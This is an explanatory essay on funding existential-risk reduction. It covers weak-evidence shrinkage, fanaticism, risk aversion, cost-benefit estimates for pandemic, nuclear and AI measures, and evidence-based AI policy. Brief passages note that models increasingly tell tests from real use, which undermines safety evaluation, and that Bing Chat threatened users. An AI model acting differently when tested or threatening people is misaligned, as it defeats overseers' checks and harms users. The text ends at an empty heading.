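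Independent estimates can help too. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of argument, and the formula shows why. With the narrow prior, the speculative project came out at 2.0x. If four researchers independently arrived at 1,000x, each with an error of 1.5, the error of their average would be half as large, and the project would come out at 8.4x, ahead of the tested project's 5.4x. If the researchers had relied on much the same sources, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the project would come out at only 2.8x.

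Sometimes a funder has to make grants to find out what opportunities exist. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described this as "giving to learn". It had found that the opportunities it heard about depended heavily on how much interest it showed in a cause, including its willingness to pay.

### Hits-based giving

A donor who discounts weak evidence can still fund projects that will probably fail. Hits-based giving means funding many long shots in the hope that a few large successes will make up for the failures. Karnofsky also argued for this in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, which was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Coefficient Giving considers them equally promising.

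Supporters of this view cite past philanthropic successes. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick paid for early research on the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment largely avoided it. One success on that scale could make up for a great many failures. Supporters also argue that projects with weak evidence are more likely to be neglected. Good evidence takes time and money to collect, so a project that already has it has often attracted other funders.

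These successes support a wide prior because they show that some projects do vastly more good than the typical one, but they don't show that donors can recognise such projects in advance. Karnofsky acknowledges in his essay that the famous cases may be survivors of a much larger number of forgotten failures. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 towards a study to find out whether they are. The success rate matters because if only one long shot in a hundred succeeds, each success has to do more than a hundred times as much good per dollar as a tested project for long shots to do more good on average.

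Coefficient Giving now sounds more cautious than Karnofsky did in 2016. It suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and says this can be a practical reason to choose safer grants. The disappointments it lists include its work on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and its grantees' campaigns after COVID-19 for pandemic preparedness money that governments mostly never authorised.

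The comparison with ordinary long shots is weakest for existential risk. Venture capitalists find out which of their companies succeeded, and doctors could count polio cases after vaccination began. An existential risk funder may never learn whether one in ten of its grants succeeded or none did, which makes it hard to get better at choosing grants.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

A funder who makes 50 independent grants, each with a 10% chance of success, has a 99.5% chance of at least one success. If each grant's chance were one in a billion, no realistic number of grants would make success similarly likely. Yet a simple expected-value calculation ranks the one-in-a-billion chance above any certain benefit, provided the possible benefit is large enough. Philosophers call this principle fanaticism. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes it as covering disasters too: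 for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some more extreme disaster is even worse.

Critics often raise this objection against strong longtermism, under which the payoffs are so large that a 1-in-300-billion cut in extinction risk can outweigh the benefits of thousands of mosquito nets.

Karnofsky thinks shrinkage deals with the most absurd cases, such as Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people. Suppose the donor's prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the stranger's claim is *X*, with an error that is also about *X*. The formula then gives a value of *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant threat gives the donor less reason to pay.

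Ord objected that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is right for such cases. Karnofsky's prior implies that any given action has about a 1 in 10<sup>23</sup> chance of being worth 10 or more. That seems far too confident, especially for someone impressed by the Green Revolution. A prior with a longer tail would discount extravagant claims less. Shrinkage also has little effect on small chances that rest on good evidence, such as the chance that a large asteroid will hit the Earth next year.

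Other ways to avoid fanaticism are to treat very small chances as zero or to cap the value of any outcome. Both have odd consequences. Suppose someone is certain to save a thousand lives, but can repeatedly multiply that number by ten, each time reducing the chance of success by 1% of its current level. Each trade looks attractive, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 500 million.

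Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to weigh small chances of huge benefits has at least one of three unpleasant features. It recommends giving up a sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a huge one, it allows someone to refuse an arbitrarily large gain because of a tiny extra risk, or it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

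Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, adds that those who reject fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on distant events they cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt. For example, if total value has a limit, then more good in ancient Egypt puts the world closer to that limit and makes any further gain today count for less. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also finds general opposition to fanaticism untenable. But according to a summary of the paper, Tarsney has not argued for fanaticism either, and suggests that its critics adopt a middle position that requires neither fanaticism nor general opposition to it.

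The case for much existential risk work doesn't depend on how philosophers settle this. The programme in the earlier example cut the risk over a century by more than eight percentage points. A donor who pays a millionth of its cost cuts the risk by about 1 in 12 million. For that donor, this is a tiny chance of a vast payoff, but the donors together are making an ordinary and fairly good bet. Voters are in a similar position. The objection is stronger against projects that would have a negligible chance of success even if everyone supported them.

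### Aversion to risk and to unknown odds

Some donors would rather prevent 500 deaths for certain than take a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory on which this preference can be rational. Expected value weights each outcome only by its probability. In Buchak's theory, the weight also depends on how the outcome ranks against the other possible outcomes, so a cautious person can give the worst ones extra weight.

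Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher choosing between two reserves. At the first she is certain to see 49 new species, and at the second she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise sees none. She would see more species on average at the second, but choosing the first seems perfectly sensible.

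Under this theory, the value of a gamble is its worst outcome plus each possible improvement multiplied by *p<sup>k</sup>*, where *p* is the chance of doing at least that well. A *k* above 1 represents caution. If *k* is 1.5, a 50% chance counts as about 35%, so the second reserve is worth only as much as saving 35 species for certain. A 10% chance counts as about 3.2%, so Coefficient Giving's riskier grant is worth as much as saving about 158 lives for certain. To match the safe grant, it would need to offer a 10% chance of saving about 15,800 lives.

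Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* replies that philanthropists can take bigger risks than investors because they face no equivalent of bankruptcy. Large funders can also average out their risks across many grants. To someone with the same *k* of 1.5, a hundred independent grants of the riskier kind would be worth about as much as saving 45,000 lives for certain, compared with 50,000 for a hundred safe grants. A donor who cares about how many people die overall, rather than how many they personally save, has even less reason to prefer the safe grant, because the uncertainty it removes is small compared with the uncertainty about millions of other deaths.

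Existential risks don't average out in this way, because there is only one world. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, caution makes prevention more attractive. With a 99% chance of survival and a *k* of 1.5, a small reduction in extinction risk counts about one and a half times as much as in an ordinary expected-value calculation.

Pettigrew gets the opposite result by including a future worse than extinction. His model assigns a 1-in-100,000 chance to a billion very happy years and a 1-in-10-million chance to a billion miserable ones, which would be as bad as the happy years would be good. With a *k* of 1.5, the happy future's weight falls to about 3 in 100 million and the miserable future's rises to about 15 in 100 million. Because preventing extinction makes both futures slightly more likely, a cautious donor would then have to regard it as harmful and prefer to hasten extinction.

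Pettigrew does not conclude that anyone should do this. He expects many people to treat it as a reason to reject longtermist values or the moral theory behind them, but he takes no side himself. The result is less robust if the money improves the future as well as making it more likely. With a *k* of 1.5, even a modest improvement makes prevention the better choice again, though more cautious donors would need a larger one.

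Donors also take risks on behalf of people who have not agreed to them. Buchak proposes that if we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this too strict, since it would let a one-in-a-million chance that someone is very cautious determine the choice. But he agrees that cautious people's attitudes should get extra weight. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous slope, and three would rather turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, even though the other five would accept the risk.

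Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown odds. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. A donor with the same attitude might prefer mosquito nets to AI safety research because the odds are clearer. But shrinkage has already reduced the estimate for the research because its evidence is weak. A donor who wants to do the most expected good would count the same weakness twice by penalising the research again.

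Ambiguity aversion doesn't clearly favour the nets, because the chance of a catastrophe is also unknown. Someone who puts it between 0.1% and 10% and plans for the worst will act as if it were 10%, which makes a project that halves the risk look a hundred times as valuable as it would at 0.1%. But they may also be pessimistic about whether the project would halve the risk, so the overall effect could go either way. Discounting also requires an estimate, and a donor who cannot say whether a project's long-run effects are good or bad in expectation doesn't have one.

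## The view that present lives alone justify the work

The case for strong longtermism rests on multiplying a tiny cut in extinction risk by an enormous number of future people. Many people who work on existential risk think the work can be justified without counting future people. If a catastrophe is likely enough in the next few decades, preventing it may be worth the money for the sake of people alive today, just as safer roads are. This argument still requires an estimate of how large the risk is and how much a project would reduce it.

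Shulman and Thornley argue for this view in detail by applying cost-benefit analysis to the United States. In this kind of analysis, a government compares a policy's cost with the monetary value of its benefits.

### A government's test

The argument starts from an estimated 17% risk of global catastrophe over a hundred years. This figure follows from Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, since the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% per decade, because 0.9815<sup>10</sup> is also about 83%.

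The world has fewer than 9 billion people, and such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of them, so each person's chance of dying if one occurred is at least 5 in 9. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

Most of the money in Shulman and Thornley's suite of measures would go towards protecting against pandemics. About $176 billion would pay for ten years of a biodefence plan from the Biden administration's 2023 budget, which includes prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Another $122 billion would build and run a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network for detecting new pathogens in waterways and wastewater. Measures against nuclear war, such as taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, might cost $10 billion, and AI safety research and governance another $10 billion.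 With a small sum for the Biological Weapons Convention, the total is about $320 billion over the decade, and they allow for up to $400 billion.

They assume that the suite would cut the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. The rest is multiplication.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death (0.1 points × 5/9) | 0.055 points |
| Expected American lives saved (× 330 million people) | 181,500 |
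| Value at $7 million a life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% (÷ 1.07<sup>10</sup>) | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive today (about 80%) | $517 billion |
| Cost | Under $400 billion |

The $7 million is a value of a statistical life, the amount a government will spend on many small reductions in risk to prevent one expected death. American agencies mostly estimate it from the extra pay people get for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each want $700 more to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they receive $7 million for one expected death.

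The benefits exceed the cost by about 60%, or by nearly 30% if only Americans alive today count. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. The $7 million is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and 7% is the highest discount rate that American regulators use. They also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets no benefit until the decade ends.

Their best guess is that the suite would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. Using the Department's main figure of $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3% raises the benefits to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost. This figure still leaves out the lives of foreigners and the benefit of preventing smaller disasters, such as pandemics on the scale of COVID-19.

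The case is weaker if the government values years of healthy life instead of lives. At $100,000 a year, the cautious version of the calculation puts the benefit at $412 billion, barely above the cost. At $50,000, a threshold that American health researchers often cite, the benefit is half that, which is less than the suite as a whole costs. Shulman and Thornley think that the $50,000 threshold is out of date and that many of the individual measures would pass it anyway.

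### A larger estimate for AI

The economist Charles Jones considers only AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) and arrives at far larger sums. He draws a comparison with the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

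In Jones's baseline case, AI brings a one-off 1% risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable half. If the country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year until then, the risk falls to:

0.5% + 0.5% × *e*<sup>−6.9*s*</sup>

Jones finds that the best share of GDP to spend, *s*, is 15.8%, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran the model 10 million times with different inputs, giving no weight to future generations in any run. The best share averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In the remaining third it was almost always zero, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little.

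But these shares look much too high by Jones's own standard. GDP per person is about $85,000, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $134,000. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include all ten years of spending when calculating the fall in risk, but only one year when calculating the cost. If the cost included all ten years, the baseline case would justify no spending. The risk would have to be about 10%, instead of 1%, to justify spending 15.8% of GDP.

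The simpler calculation still holds. A programme that removed a 1% risk entirely would be worth up to $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Much therefore depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and the two papers make very different assumptions about this. Jones assumes that spending a year of American GDP, about $31 trillion, would cut the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume, even in their cautious version, that $1 trillion would achieve the same cut.

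Jones still recommends spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026). That would be easy to defend under Shulman and Thornley's assumption about effectiveness, but not under Jones's own unless the risk is several times higher than 1%.

### A donor's price

A donor who values everyone's life equally would instead compare the suite with the best health charities, which save a life for roughly $5,000. Cutting the risk of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation. At $400 billion, that is $80,000 a life, or $16,000 if the cut is 0.5 points. To match the charities, the suite would have to cut the risk by 1.6 points, nearly all of the 1.85% that Shulman and Thornley start with.

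The figure of 5 billion deaths is a minimum. If a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people now alive, the cost per life saved would fall from $80,000 to $50,000. But mosquito nets mainly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average catastrophe victim.

The same suite can be worth funding for a government but not for a donor, because the two have different alternatives. The American government would pay about $2.2 million for each American life saved, well below the $7 million per life it is willing to pay for safer roads. A donor can save a life for $5,000 by funding mosquito nets in places where people die for lack of them. The government cannot save its own citizens at that price, because hardly any Americans die for that reason.

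The government's limit of $7 million per life saved is 1,400 times the donor's $5,000. The government counts only about 1 in 27 of the lives saved, because most of the people at risk are foreigners, and discounting roughly halves the value of the lives it counts. Its test is still about 26 times easier to pass than the donor's.

A person can therefore consistently vote for the suite and give their own money to a malaria charity. But a donor could also pay for a campaign to get the suite funded, rather than for the suite itself. If a $100 million campaign raised the chance that Congress funds the suite by one percentage point, it would save 50,000 lives in expectation, at $2,000 each. This estimate leaves out whatever good the government would otherwise have done with its $400 billion, and the one percentage point is a guess that nobody could check afterwards, much like Hilton's 67%.

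A donor could also fund only the most cost-effective parts of the suite. AI gets only about 3% of the money, although it accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's estimates. If the suite reduced each of the three risks by the same proportion, the AI work would save lives for about $3,500 each, which is competitive with mosquito nets, while the rest would cost about $140,000 per life saved. Shulman and Thornley don't divide their 0.1 points this way, and there's no particular reason to think the proportions would be equal. But cost-effectiveness could easily vary this much within the suite.

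### Whether donors need longtermism

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that AI might kill readers under about 50 and everyone they know, so there's little need to persuade them first that people in the year 30,000 matter as much as they do. He thought longtermists and thoughtful "short-termists" would rarely disagree about what to do.

Alexander tested this with a rough calculation. A one-in-a-million chance of preventing the end of humanity saves about 7,000 living people in expectation, and charities of the kind GiveWell recommends could save that many for $30 million. He thought $30 million spent on existential risk could probably buy a much larger reduction than one in a million. But Shulman and Thornley's suite would cost $400 million for each one-in-a-million reduction, or $80 million on their more hopeful estimate. If those costs are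 typical, the health charities would save more living people per dollar.

The forecaster Eli Lifland replied with *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* (2022), which compares costs per present life saved. On the face of it, his figures support Alexander:

| Work | Cost per present life saved |
|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 |
| Engineered pandemics | $1,000 |
| Nuclear war | $1,250 |
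| Health charities (GiveWell's estimate) | $4,500 |

Lifland drew a more cautious conclusion because he knew how the numbers were estimated. The AI figure uses an old estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that spending another $100 million a year would reduce the risk by 1%. Lifland assumed 30 years of spending and took the 1% to mean a hundredth of Ord's 10% risk. That gives $3 billion to save 8 million lives, or $375 per life.

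The pandemic figure is less reliable. A published estimate that $250 billion would cut the risk by 1% works out to $104,167 per life saved. That estimate was presented as conservative, so Lifland considered dividing the cost by 10 to 100 and chose the optimistic end of that range, partly because the same work would prevent smaller pandemics. Whether pandemic work is more cost-effective than mosquito nets depends entirely on that adjustment.

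He therefore treated existential risk work and health charities as roughly equal, to within a factor of 10 or 100. He concluded that a strong preference for existential risk work may require caring about future people. He also objected to using Shulman's cost-benefit argument to guide donors. He thought donors should compare a project with the best use of their money anywhere in the world, whatever the American government is willing to pay.

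A commenter pointed out that Lifland's costs are too low even if his risk estimates are right, because a catastrophe in 2090 would kill few of the people alive today. Most of them will have died of something else by then. Shulman and Thornley largely avoid this problem by looking only ten years ahead, which is why about 80% of the benefit in their analysis goes to people alive today.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, added that donors should consider the effect of each additional dollar. He guessed that the first $1 billion spent on existential risk is very cost-effective, but that tens of billions would probably follow over the next few decades. Someone who gives now only adds to that larger total, where Todd thought returns were probably 10 to 100 times lower. That would raise Lifland's $375 a life to between $3,750 and $37,500, so a donor who counts only present people could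 reasonably choose the nets.

Lifland guessed that each doubling of total spending removes about the same amount of risk. The cost of saving one more life then rises in proportion to total spending, so a cost of $375 becomes $4,500 after total spending has grown twelvefold. Lifland also thought the early returns might be lower than Todd supposed, because AI safety was a young field that might have no easy problems to solve first.

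Todd didn't think any of this made strong longtermism necessary. He thought existential risk would probably be the top priority for someone who valued all future generations at 10 to 100 times the present one, which is far less than the strong longtermist's figure. Most people care somewhat about their descendants, and he expected many of these people to choose existential risk work if they thought it through.

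### How much more longtermists would spend

A government that followed strong longtermism would fund most of the same projects as one that followed cost-benefit analysis, but it would spend much more. Shulman and Thornley argue that, because of diminishing returns, the extra money would buy little extra safety.

This is partly because cost-benefit analysis already justifies funding the best projects, and because each project makes the others less useful. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people this decade, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak would lead to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research might halve the first chance, and an observatory might halve the second. Either alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would then cut it by only 0.25.

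The multiplication is right, but a strong longtermist would still consider a quarter of a percentage point an enormous benefit. So whether the extra money buys "little" depends on the moral view that the argument is meant to set aside. Shulman and Thornley also make a political argument that doesn't have this problem. They say voters would not accept the taxes and cuts that strong longtermism would require, so longtermists would get more done by asking for what cost-benefit analysis supports.

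Governments would also fund some different projects under the two approaches. A longtermist government would build refuges and would probably move some money from work on nuclear war to work on AI and pandemics, since civilisation would probably recover from a nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley would let voters decide how much to spend on refuges. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year each to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive refuges.

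William MacAskill, replying to Alexander, doubted that the two sides agree at all and said that any agreement would be fragile. Someone who cares only about people alive today might learn how much AI could do for them, decide that the danger is small in comparison and want to build it faster. Similarly, Jones found in an earlier paper that if AI also lowers mortality, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. For example, someone who wants to live as long as possible and expects AI to double their remaining years should accept any risk of immediate death below 50%. A longtermist would find a risk like that appalling. Both would still want research that makes AI safer without delaying it, but they could vote differently on whether to slow AI down.

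### A thousand possible worlds

All of these calculations need a figure for how much risk the work removes. Shulman and Thornley defend theirs by imagining an enormous set of worlds that resemble ours in every way we know about and differ in the ways we are unsure of. If we think something has a 55% chance of being true, it is true in 55% of the worlds. They claim that their suite would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one world in a thousand, which they call "a low bar".

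The bar sounds low because, on Ord's estimates, catastrophe would strike 18 or 19 of every thousand worlds within the decade, and the suite would have to save just one. Nobody can count these worlds, so the thought experiment only puts the same guess in a form that is easier to accept. The bar would not sound low if the decade's risk were 0.2%, since catastrophe would then strike two worlds in a thousand and the suite would have to save half of them. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that this decade may be safer than later ones, because the most dangerous AI systems and pathogens may be more than ten years away.

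Their conclusion is quite sensitive to the guess. In this table, the cautious column uses a value of $7 million per life and a 7% discount rate, and the next column uses $11.8 million and 3%.

| Cut in the decade's risk | Benefit ÷ cost, cautious | Benefit ÷ cost, less cautious | Donor's cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 8.1 | 20 | $16,000 |
| 0.1 points | 1.6 | 4.0 | $80,000 |
| 0.01 points | 0.16 | 0.40 | $800,000 |

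Shulman and Thornley assume that the suite lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. If it is ten times less effective than that, it fails the government's test on either set of values. To break even, it must lower the risk by about 0.06 points on the more cautious values, or about 0.025 points on the less cautious ones. A tenfold error is quite possible, because nobody has measured the effect and Shulman and Thornley's own two figures differ by a factor of five. The argument is safer if it starts from their best guess of 0.5 points. If that guess is ten times too high, the suite falls just short on the cautious values and returns twice its cost on the others.

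The case for the suite is therefore reasonable but not overwhelming, and some of its parts have much better support than others. Leaving out future people doesn't remove the need for evidence, because the case still depends on a guess about effectiveness, and errors in that guess matter more. If a strong longtermist's estimate is ten times too high, the project usually still looks better than anything else, whereas a government that counts only present lives would waste several hundred billion dollars by making the same mistake.

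### Other estimates of AI risk

Ord's 10% estimate for AI affects how believable a cut of 0.1 percentage points is, but it doesn't enter the multiplication directly. If we assume for simplicity that the suite removes the same share of the risk, however large the risk is, then cutting 1.85% by 0.1 points means removing about 5.4% of the risk.

Estimates of the risk from AI made in 2026 vary widely. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey of AI experts conducted in May and June. Their median estimate of the chance that, by 2100, AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that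 such numbers are not based on any data.

The next table keeps Ord's figures for pandemics and nuclear war, spreads each long-range AI estimate evenly over the years it covers, and uses the cautious values. The last column treats the $10 billion of AI work as a separate project that removes 5.4% of the AI risk.

| Estimate for AI | AI risk per decade | Benefit ÷ cost, whole suite | Donor's cost per life, whole suite | Donor's cost per life, AI work only |
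|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.3% | 0.95 | $136,000 | $14,000 |
| Ord | 1.0% | 1.6 | $80,000 | $3,500 |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1.4% | 1.9 | $67,000 | $2,600 |
| Hubinger | 10% | 9.4 | $14,000 | $370 |

The government's answer changes less than one might expect, because most of the suite's money goes to pandemics. Even on the lowest estimate, the suite almost breaks even. The slow scenario also looks increasingly out of date. It assumes AI will still be only a capable assistant in 2030, but OpenAI was already releasing collections of new mathematics by its AI in October 2026.

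The AI estimate matters more to donors. At the lowest estimate, the AI work costs more per life saved than mosquito nets, and at the other three it costs less. The whole suite would match the nets only if the risk from AI was about 29% within the decade. Some researchers put the risk higher. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk of extinction at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. At 70%, the suite would save lives for about $2,100 each.

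That price is right only if the suite would still remove 5.4% of the risk, which is doubtful. Someone who puts the risk at 70% probably thinks safety research is failing and little time is left to fix it. They may expect another $10 billion of research to achieve little, and prefer to spend the money on a campaign to slow AI down.

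## The view that waiting for proof is itself too risky

Some people think waiting for proof of the risk from AI is itself risky, because the proof may come too late to prevent a catastrophe, or the catastrophe itself may be the proof. They would act on weak evidence if a needless precaution would do little harm compared with a missed danger. Waiting for better evidence can still seem responsible, because estimates of the risk differ so much.

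In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Acting early may lock in rules that don't work or even do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. They wrote the report for governments, with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and don't recommend either course.

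Evidence about AI arrives slowly, partly because researchers often can't say why a model produced a particular output, and tests before release often fail to predict how it will behave in use. Testing is getting harder because more models can now distinguish tests from real use. Developers also keep much of what they know private. The best systems improve from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, so even clear evidence may come too late for lawmakers to use.

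### When to act and when to wait

In a simple model, the choice between acting now and waiting for proof depends on four quantities. Let *C* be the cost of acting, and *L* the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts in time. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, and *q* the chance that, if it is real, proof comes early enough to act on. Suppose acting prevents the whole loss and nobody finds proof of a danger that isn't real.

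Acting now costs *C* whether or not the danger is real. Waiting costs nothing if there is no danger. If there is one, waiting costs *C* when proof comes in time and *L* when it doesn't, so the expected cost of waiting is *pqC* + *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. Acting now is cheaper when *C* is less than that, or:

*C*(1 − *pq*) < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

With a 10% chance that the danger is real and a 70% chance of timely proof, the left side is 0.93*C* and the right side is 0.03*L*. If the loss would be 1,000 times the cost of acting, the right side is 30*C*, and acting now is much better. If it would be only 20 times the cost, the right side is 0.6*C*, and waiting is better. The two choices are equally good when the loss is 31 times the cost.

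The next table turns the rule around and gives the smallest *p* that justifies acting now.

| Loss ÷ cost of acting | No chance of timely proof | 70% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 15% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.33% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.0033% | 0.02% |

People who disagree sharply about AI can therefore agree on cheap measures. If a measure costs a hundred-thousandth of the loss, and there is a 70% chance of timely proof, a 1-in-30,000 chance of danger is enough to justify it. With expensive measures, however, a modest disagreement about *p* or *q* can reverse the answer.

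If acting prevents only part of the loss, *L* shrinks in proportion. For example, Shulman and Thornley's suite would remove about 5.4% of the risk. When the loss is 1,000 times the cost, an action with that effect needs a *p* of about 6% rather than 0.33%.

Nobody can measure *p* or *q* for a catastrophe that has never happened, so the rule can't settle an argument between people whose guesses differ. Like other expected-value calculations, it can also be criticized for fanaticism.

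### Dangers that leave little evidence

A high evidence bar works best if the available evidence is a fair sample of the dangers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that it isn't, and that policymakers who rely on that evidence will systematically neglect some risks.

One argument against waiting for proof is that companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant that occasionally threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from the mistake.

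Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, and anyone can check whether the training worked. The same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or traits, which is much harder to detect. A regulator who counted only the easily measured harm might conclude that the problem had gone away.

Dangers without precedent are the hardest to see. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped engineers discount the warnings. But the record was weak evidence of safety, because even if each launch had a 10% chance of disaster, nine in a row would succeed 39% of the time.

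Casper and colleagues also point out that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer made a similar case against acting on climate change. Casper and colleagues see a resemblance in recent arguments about AI. They note that five of the 17 researchers who signed a 2024 call for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that the document did not disclose.

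These precedents are less helpful than they look. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the doctor was resisting strong evidence. The tobacco case shows that a demand for proof can be insincere, but not that governments should act when the evidence is weak. A critic's company ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but not to reject it.

The ozone layer is a better precedent. Scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction prompted them to look for it. However, they could base their prediction on well-understood chemistry, an advantage that AI researchers lack.

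### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a good reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they see it as a reason to hurry with process regulation, because that helps people find out what the dangers are.

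They propose 15 goals of the second kind:

| Purpose | Goals |
|---|---|
| To know which systems exist | Registration of advanced models; basic facts about each model and its intended behaviour; records of computing power |
| To learn what could go wrong | Developers' own risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks |
| To check that developers are prepared | Records of security measures; records of shutdown procedures |
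| To learn from experience | Monitoring after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| To keep the information honest | Government AI institutes; public access to redacted documents; courts able to compare a developer's documents with its rivals'; protection for whistleblowers |

By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these goals and partly adopted five more as of February 2025. Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, a government AI institute. Several jurisdictions have since introduced rules on transparency and incident reporting, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to know how useful these will be.

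The act-or-wait rule shows what such information could be worth. In the earlier example where waiting was right, the loss was 20 times the cost of acting, and waiting had an expected cost of 0.67*C*. If better reporting raised the chance of timely proof from 70% to 90%, that expected cost would fall to 0.29*C*. It would therefore be worth spending up to 0.38*C* on the reporting, more than a third of the cost of acting, and the paperwork should usually cost far less.

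The main objections are that the goals would burden developers and make stricter laws more likely. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to meet many of these goals. They accept that the information might lead to stricter laws, but only by giving lawmakers convincing evidence that such laws are needed.

A more practical difficulty is that companies have a reason not to look for dangers. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put safety worries in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. Casper and colleagues therefore want the law to require records as well as disclosure. A company could still meet such a requirement with pages of reassuring boilerplate, so someone outside the company would have to check the records.

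In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of the most advanced AI models, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". He also asked three senior researchers to lead a report on how the state should regulate AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) takes a broad view of evidence that includes observed harms, simulations, tests in which people try to make a system misbehave, and the history of other technologies.

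Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify", meaning that companies should publish safety information and independent assessors should be able to check it. They also recommend protecting whistleblowers and collecting reports of harm after release. These recommendations overlap heavily with the 15 goals of Casper and colleagues, even though Bommasani was the first author of the 2024 call for evidence-based policy that they criticised.

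Support for this approach goes well beyond California. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which records points of agreement among AI researchers worldwide, also asks policymakers to get leading developers to report more. The remaining dispute is mostly about substantive regulation.

### The case against acting on guesses

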